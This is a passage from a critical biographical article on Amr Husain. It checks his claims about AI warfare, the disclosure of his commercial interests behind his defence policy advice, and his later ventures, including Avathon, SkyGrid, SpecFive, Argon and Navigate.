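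He gave no figures for either project and didn't say how many pilots took part, how experienced they were, or whether any of the work was tried outside the simulator. Both tasks suit reinforcement learning, so the results may well be real, but readers have no way to judge them.

The AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 are much better evidence. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised them. Husain gave the score as 5–1 to the AI, but Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event, reports that software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. His mistake weakened his own case by understating the AI's win. He did acknowledge questions about the fairness of the rules. The contest was also a simulated duel in which nobody had to tell enemies from friends or civilians, so it shows more about flying skill than about the ability to run a war.

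Husain also claimed that most of the scenarios in *Hyperwar* had "already come to pass". One described autonomous drones attacking oil installations, and he wrote that this "actually happened" two years later at Abqaiq in Saudi Arabia. The attack came in September 2019, about a year after the book, and involved cruise missiles as well as drones. The book was right about the target and the threat from fairly cheap weapons. But a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without making any decisions, and Husain offers no evidence that those at Abqaiq did more. Nor does he offer such evidence for his other example, China's conversion of old J-6 and J-7 fighters into drones. Neither case shows the collapse of the OODA loop, the book's central prediction.

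### Critics of the race for speed

The American Security Project argued in 2021 that AI was far from ready for war on this scale. It warned that poor data and opaque software could lead AI to choose the wrong targets or escalate a conflict, and said the military should test it rigorously first. Husain replies to sceptics in PRISM that they extrapolate from the past, and that the absence of an AI capable of long independent action in battle doesn't prove that nobody can build one. This is a good answer to people who think such an AI is impossible, but it doesn't address the American Security Project's argument that AI isn't ready yet.

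Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* warns that the pursuit of speed makes forces brittle and undermines trust. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made the related point at a 2018 briefing with Husain that people can fool image-recognition software with specially altered data. Husain and Allen's answer is the swarm, which can lose some drones and keep operating. This works against gunfire but less well against deception, because a trick that fools one drone may fool every other drone with the same software.

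Scharre has also raised the danger to stability in a crisis, legal problems and the risk of hitting one's own side, in Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI and security, listed the pressure on militaries to move at machine speed among her concerns in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Husain accepts that the pressure exists but treats it as a reason to hurry. He concedes in PRISM that countries will be more likely to attack when they can do it precisely, from far away and with no people involved, but he has no proposal for reducing that risk.

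Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) argue in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that speed could pull command up to political leaders, cut out the advice of qualified staff, and make it tempting to strike first. Husain and Allen expect command to spread out instead, because software is easy to copy and can make decisions throughout a force. That partly answers the concern about command moving up to political leaders. Husain's assurance that humans will choose whether to start a war does little to address the temptation to strike first, since a leader who believes that the faster side wins has a strong reason to start one.

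### A defence business alongside the theory

SparkCognition won its best-known early defence contract within weeks of "On Hyperwar". On 3 August 2017, SparkCognition (2017) announced an award from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, then called DIUx, for the first stage of Project Quantum. The software would look for patterns in Air Force data and estimate the effects of budget decisions, such as how retiring a type of aircraft would affect costs and staffing. It did not involve weapons. Allen, quoted as a board member, predicted that it would "revolutionize" how the Air Force does business. But Federal Times' *DIUx awards AI contract to help Air Force decision making* (2017) reported that the first phase would last 60 days and that SparkCognition would be competing with other companies.

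The company also hired Wendy Anderson to run its defense business (Anderson, 2017). She had been chief of staff to Ash Carter before he became defense secretary. SparkCognition later began a project with the British Army. In July 2019, it named Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon two years earlier and had contributed to *Hyperwar*, to its advisory board (SparkCognition, 2019). Husain said Work would "further refine our concept of Hyperwar", and Work said he hoped to help bridge the relationship between the company and the Pentagon.

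SparkCognition launched SparkCognition Government Systems (SGS), a wholly owned subsidiary for defence and government work, on 26 May 2020 (SparkCognition, 2020). Husain, Allen and Work sat on its board with the former Air Force under secretary Lisa Disbrow and the retired admiral John Richardson. Work chaired the board, according to Husain's website. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, became a strategic adviser. The general manager, Logan Jones, came from HorizonX, Boeing's venture arm and a SparkCognition investor (Rivers, 2020).

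At the launch, Husain said the company had invented weapons that used AI, built prototypes of some and patented many others (Glover, 2020, *SparkCognition Unveils New Defense-Focused AI Company*). He didn't describe the prototypes. The following May, SparkCognition Government Systems (2021) announced a contract for more modest work, improving an Air Force training programme under a small-business research award shared with the firm Intrinsic.

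### Advisory roles

Husain also met several of these people in policy work. In March 2018 he joined a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2018) lists Work as co-chair and Flournoy as a member, so both knew Husain through the task force before they advised his companies. The other co-chair, the computer scientist Andrew Moore, wanted humans to keep ultimate authority. The task force ran until 2023, according to CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)*.

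At the opening briefing, according to CNAS's *Transcript* (2018), Husain argued that the United States had lost more than sales by refusing to export armed drones to some allies, because those countries bought Chinese drones and China could use the data from them to improve the next model. He also contrasted about $1.2 billion in annual US government funding for AI with $150 billion in China. This comparison was misleading because the Chinese figure matches the size that Beijing wanted its core AI industry to reach by 2030, not a yearly government budget.

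The board page of SGS, now called Avathon Government, also lists Husain as a member of NATO's Maritime Unmanned Systems Innovation Advisory Board, which deals with uncrewed vessels and related technology. The page doesn't include the date he joined or details of his advice.

### Commercial interest and disclosure

Husain had a direct financial interest in the policies he recommended. When C4ISRNET asked in 2017 what the government should fund, his list included natural language software and predictive maintenance, both of which SparkCognition sold. In PRISM he asked the Pentagon to pay start-ups more to experiment, buy AI from "younger, innovative companies" when it upgraded existing equipment, put successful experiments in front of troops early, and create fast funding to turn them into working systems. SparkCognition stood to gain from all four. He had already complained about slow procurement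 at CNAS, saying that military buying cycles took five to seven years while the field had "a revolution every 60 days".

This doesn't make the advice wrong. Kendall and Work had voiced the worry about faster rivals while they were in government, and Work did so three years before he became a SparkCognition adviser. Slow purchasing is a real obstacle for a young company. But readers needed to know who stood to benefit, and what they learned varied:

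| Publication | Husain's company role | Allen's or Work's company role |
|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET interview, August 2017 | stated | Allen's board seat not stated |
| MeriTalk, 2018 | stated | Allen's board seat not stated |
| PRISM, November 2021 | stated for SparkCognition and SkyGrid, but not SGS | neither stated |
| Summary of a Pentagon talk, December 2021 | stated | Allen's not stated |

The book was more transparent in one respect, since SparkCognition Press published it. Defense One's *Author Archive* also identifies Husain as SparkCognition's chief executive beside his opinion pieces. In one of them, he predicted that the Pentagon's most essential suppliers would be those that mastered robotics and AI.

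The gaps in disclosure mostly concern Allen and Work. In PRISM, Husain cites both as people who had warned for years about cheap autonomous weapons. Both had joined the SGS board the year before, but a reader would naturally take them for independent authorities. *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) summarises the December talk, which was for a Defense Department programme, a potential customer. Its biography of Allen mentions his presidency of the Brookings Institution and his military career, but not SparkCognition.

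## Leaving the chief executive posts, the Avathon name and new ventures, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2023 Husain was chief executive of both SparkCognition and SkyGrid. By the end of February 2024 he had handed over both jobs, though he stayed on the two boards. Since then he has worked mainly as a chairman and adviser.

### Two handovers

Husain left the chief executive post at SkyGrid first. On 28 August 2023, the company announced that Jia Xu had become chief executive, that Husain would remain on the board and that Boeing had added to its investment. It gave no reason for the change of chief executive.

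On 23 January 2024, SparkCognition (2024) named Pervinder Johar as its next chief executive, effective 26 February. Johar came from Blume Global, a logistics software company he had led, and had earlier held senior posts at Hewlett Packard and several software firms. Husain praised Johar's record in "scaling technology businesses" and expected faster growth. SparkCognition did not say why Husain was leaving the post.

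Biographies give different dates for his departure as chief executive. The Milken Institute website lists him in the post until the end of 2023, and UT Austin Computer Science gives "through 2023". A biography issued by WorldQuant Predictive, where he took a post in March 2024, gives "early 2024", which fits SparkCognition's timetable. The 2024 date is more reliable, since Milken's speakers write their own biographies and the institute doesn't check them.

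### From SparkCognition to Avathon

On 17 October 2024, nearly eight months after Johar took over, the company presented itself as "Avathon, formerly SparkCognition". In the same announcement, Avathon (2024) introduced a new industrial AI platform and reported the move of its headquarters from Austin to Pleasanton, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Johar said Silicon Valley offered talent, similar companies and a faster pace of innovation. The company kept its Austin operation and promised to expand it.

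In November, when Avathon (2024) announced plans to triple its Indian workforce within two years, Johar said the rebranding was meant to communicate "the real-world applications of AI" in industries such as energy and aviation. Neither this announcement nor the earlier one explains the word "Avathon".

Under Husain, SparkCognition had sold separate products for forecasting failures, detecting malware and analysing text. Avathon now offered a single platform for keeping expensive machines running, speeding up new production and protecting workers. Combining these functions makes some sense, since a safety team can also use a forecast that a pump will fail to keep people away from it. But the October announcement has little about the engineering, so it is hard to tell how much of the platform was new software rather than older products under a new name.

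The best sign of demand is the November announcement that Avathon had contracts to monitor safety for major Indian oil and gas companies at 17,000 retail outlets, 83 terminals and 15 airport fuelling stations. The announcement doesn't give the number of sites already in operation.

Husain is still a director. Avathon's *Board Members* listed him in June 2026, alongside John Allen, and his 2026 Milken biography also describes him as one. As a director he may have voted on the new name and the move, but Johar announced and explained them.

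### SkyGrid's new owners

When Xu took over, SkyGrid still called itself "a Boeing, SparkCognition company". By June 2025 Boeing owned all of it, according to Revolution.Aero's *Wisk to take SkyGrid under wing*. Boeing must have acquired SparkCognition's share in the 21 months between, but the 2025 announcement doesn't give the date or price.

On 9 June 2025, Wisk (2025) announced that SkyGrid would become its subsidiary. Boeing wholly owned Wisk, which was developing a self-flying air taxi, and planned to transfer its SkyGrid shares to Wisk after a transition period. The university's biography of Husain says that SkyGrid was "acquired in 2025". This overstates a transfer within Boeing, unless it refers to Boeing's purchase of SparkCognition's share.

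SkyGrid, whose main public product under Husain was an app for drone pilots, was now building traffic management for air taxis and other self-flying aircraft, including services to help them share the sky with existing traffic. Wisk and SkyGrid also wanted to establish "automated flight rules". Regulators wrote the current rules, one set for flying by sight and one for flying by instruments, for aircraft with a pilot.

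Wisk promised that SkyGrid would continue to serve outside customers and that its platform would work with any maker's aircraft. This may be difficult, because air taxi companies have reason to hesitate before sharing their flight plans with a competitor's subsidiary.

On 10 August 2026, Archer Aviation, another air taxi developer, agreed to buy Wisk, SkyGrid and the military drone maker Insitu, as Boeing announced in *Archer to Shape Physical AI Future of Aerospace and Defense* (2026). The sale closed on 1 December 2026, and SkyGrid is now joining Archer's air taxi and AI unit.

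According to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026), Boeing received about 155.3 million Archer shares and became Archer's largest shareholder. The shares were worth about $972 million when the companies announced the deal and $545 million when it closed. Boeing also received warrants, which let it buy more shares later at a fixed price.

The sale price does not show what SkyGrid was worth, because it covered three businesses, including Insitu, which alone brings in more than $200 million a year. Husain's 2026 Milken biography describes his time as a SkyGrid director in the past tense, so he seems to have left the board before the sale closed.

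### WorldQuant Foundry

Husain's first new post after SparkCognition was chairman of WorldQuant Predictive, which sold AI-based forecasts to businesses. Its founder, Igor Tulchinsky, also founded the investment firm WorldQuant, a separate company. Husain said at the time that WorldQuant Predictive aimed to build a portfolio of technology companies on a shared forecasting platform.

That plan closely resembles WorldQuant Foundry, which Tulchinsky launched in November 2024 with Husain as chairman and Steven Lau as chief executive. The Foundry started as an incubator, which helps new companies get going, and now calls itself a venture studio, which usually takes a larger part in creating them. It focuses on "exponential technologies", a loose term for technologies that improve at a compounding rate.

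WorldQuant Foundry has little to show so far. In March 2025, it cited a partnership with the start-up accelerator StartX. A year later, it appointed the physicist Dmitry Green as its senior adviser on quantum computing. Green has a strong scientific record and two decades of experience at hedge funds, so he may well help the Foundry choose investments. But neither announcement names a company that the Foundry has built.

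### SpecFive's radios

SpecFive, an Austin company that Husain founded and chairs, makes small radios for places without phone coverage. They form a mesh network, in which each device passes on messages for the others:

1. A user types a message, and the device broadcasts it by radio.
2. Any other device within range picks it up and broadcasts it again.
3. The message continues from device to device until it reaches the recipient or runs out of permitted hops.

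If each device can reach five kilometres, a message relayed by two other devices can travel up to 15 kilometres. The network works without phone masts as long as there are enough users in the right places. SpecFive's devices run on Meshtastic, an open-source system for LoRa radios, which send small amounts of data over long distances with little power. This suits text messages and locations but not ordinary phone calls. The Pulse, described in Field Technologies Online's *SpecFive Launches Pulse* (2025), therefore combines mesh texting with a UHF radio for speech.

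Of Husain's current ventures, SpecFive has the clearest evidence of finished products. The electronics site Hackster covered one of them in *Spec5's Ranger Is an Espressif ESP32-Powered Ready-to-Run Meshtastic Communicator*. The Ranger is a handheld device with a keyboard, a trackball and about eight hours of active battery life. SpecFive listed a more powerful handheld, the Nomad, for $399.99 through its own shop, Amazon, Tindie and Etsy, but the listings don't show how many were sold. Meshtastic is free for anyone to use, so SpecFive mainly offers the convenience of hardware that works out of the box.

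In August 2025, SpecFive (2025) announced the Nomad 2, a portable Linux computer that can also monitor nearby radio signals. The company suggested using it to watch for drones, which brings SpecFive closer to Husain's earlier defence work. In March 2025, SpecFive (2025) announced an agreement on emergency communications with Freedom Link Group, a non-profit organisation in north-east Texas. The group's founder hoped to extend the mesh over "tens of thousands of square miles".

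### Argon's robots

Husain founded Argon Mechatronics with Zaib Husain. He is its chairman, and Zaib Husain is its chief executive. The company launched its first two products in October 2024 at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh (Argon Mechatronics, 2024). One is a low-cost SCARA arm, a common type of factory robot that moves quickly horizontally while staying stiff vertically. It has 12 interchangeable tool heads, and Argon aims it at small and medium-sized manufacturers.

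The other, Argon One, joins two such arms and adds computer vision. Each arm can hold a different tool, for jobs such as milling, engraving, laser work and 3D printing. Argon calls it "the world's first engineering-oriented humanoid", but the description has no mention of legs or walking, so it sounds closer to a two-armed workstation than to a walking robot. This could be an advantage in a factory, because a stationary machine is simpler and doesn't have to balance.

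The launch announcement includes no prices, test results or customers. It shows that Argon had a design and something to unveil, but not that a manufacturer had started using either robot.

### Navigate's data market

Husain co-founded Navigate, the oldest of these ventures, while he was still running SparkCognition. According to The Block's *Alan Howard invests in Polygon-based web3 data startup Navigate* (2022), its five founders included three others with SparkCognition ties, and it raised $7.6 million. Investors bought rights to future digital tokens, called NVG8, not ordinary shares.

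The idea was to pay people in these tokens for useful data, such as dashcam pictures, drone images and weather readings, which software companies, carmakers and researchers would buy. Navigate planned to start with a map of major cities that its users would keep up to date. It later turned to data for AI, which people could supply through a browser extension or by labelling material in a game.

Navigate launched the token on 26 February 2025. CoinMarketCap's *Navigate price* repeats a claim that the number of data contributors had grown from 5,000 to 180,000 in roughly the previous three months. Many people will install a browser extension for a free reward, so even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that anybody wanted to buy their data.

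By November 2026, CoinGecko's *Navigate NVG8 Price* showed the token down 99.8 percent from its peak, with no trading on any exchange the site tracks. The roughly 252 million tokens in circulation had a nominal value of about $21,000; at the peak price, they would have been worth $14 million.

A business can survive the collapse of its token, and Husain's 2026 Milken biography still lists him as Navigate's chairman. But Navigate designed the token as its way of rewarding contributors, and they have much less reason to provide data if they can't sell the token.

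### The University of Texas

Husain has also become more prominent at his old university. He sits on advisory bodies for its computer science department, its president and Dell Medical School. The College of Natural Sciences has inducted him into its Hall of Honor, and in 2025 the university gave him its Presidential Citation. The university doesn't award honorary degrees and uses the citation to recognise people who have served it or brought it distinction.

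On 10 May 2025, Husain was the speaker at the undergraduate graduation ceremonies of the UT Austin College of Natural Sciences. To introduce him, the college reprinted part of an earlier interview in which he explained his interest in science. He argued that human nature has hardly changed in 250,000 years. People behave badly under stress but can behave decently when they have "abundance and hope", and he thinks only science and technology can create that abundance.

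This optimistic view leaves out how people share the abundance. His writing on war also complicates it, since he had argued that the same technology would make attacks cheaper and more likely.

### *The Cybernetic Society* and later statements

Husain addressed both sides of the question in *The Cybernetic Society: How Humans and Machines Will Shape the Future Together*, which Basic Books published in August 2025. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which the result of one action helps determine the next. For example, a thermostat measures a room's temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures again.

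Husain argues that people and machines are merging into larger systems of this kind. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Cybernetic Society* describes a loop in which AI systems use live data to give people information, people act on it, and the results become training data for the machines, so that people and machines change each other. Husain expects this to profoundly affect politics and the economy as well as technology.

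He sees "wondrous possibilities" in Neom, Saudi Arabia's planned megacity, and treats Amazon's warehouse robots as a success. He says brain implants such as Neuralink's raise questions about privacy and who will be able to afford them. He calls the autonomous drones and ground vehicles in Ukraine and Gaza "bone-chilling", a marked change of tone from the impatience of his 2021 PRISM article.

The reviewer found the book accessible and "cautiously optimistic", with equal attention to benefits and dangers, and called it "a solid lay of the land". The reviewer was praising it as a survey, not claiming that its theory is new. The endorsements on the publisher's page, HBG Library's *The Cybernetic Society*, are warmer. In one of them, the former Singaporean diplomat Kishore Mahbubani puts more weight on the danger that technology will come to dominate people.

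In October 2025, Husain spoke at the Riyadh conference on a panel about whether AI models truly reason or only imitate reasoning. He said that existing data "goes so far", and that a useful system must also "go out and learn and adapt", according to WorldQuant Foundry. This is a sensible point about industrial AI, because a model trained only on a turbine's past data may not recognise a new kind of fault, but it doesn't settle the panel's question.

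On another panel there, about how advanced technology survives periods of hype, he said the test should be whether it can "solve real problems that make real money right now". His published comments on Green's appointment in March 2026 were about quantum computing, which he said "can play an important role in the future", a longer timescale than his test seems to allow.
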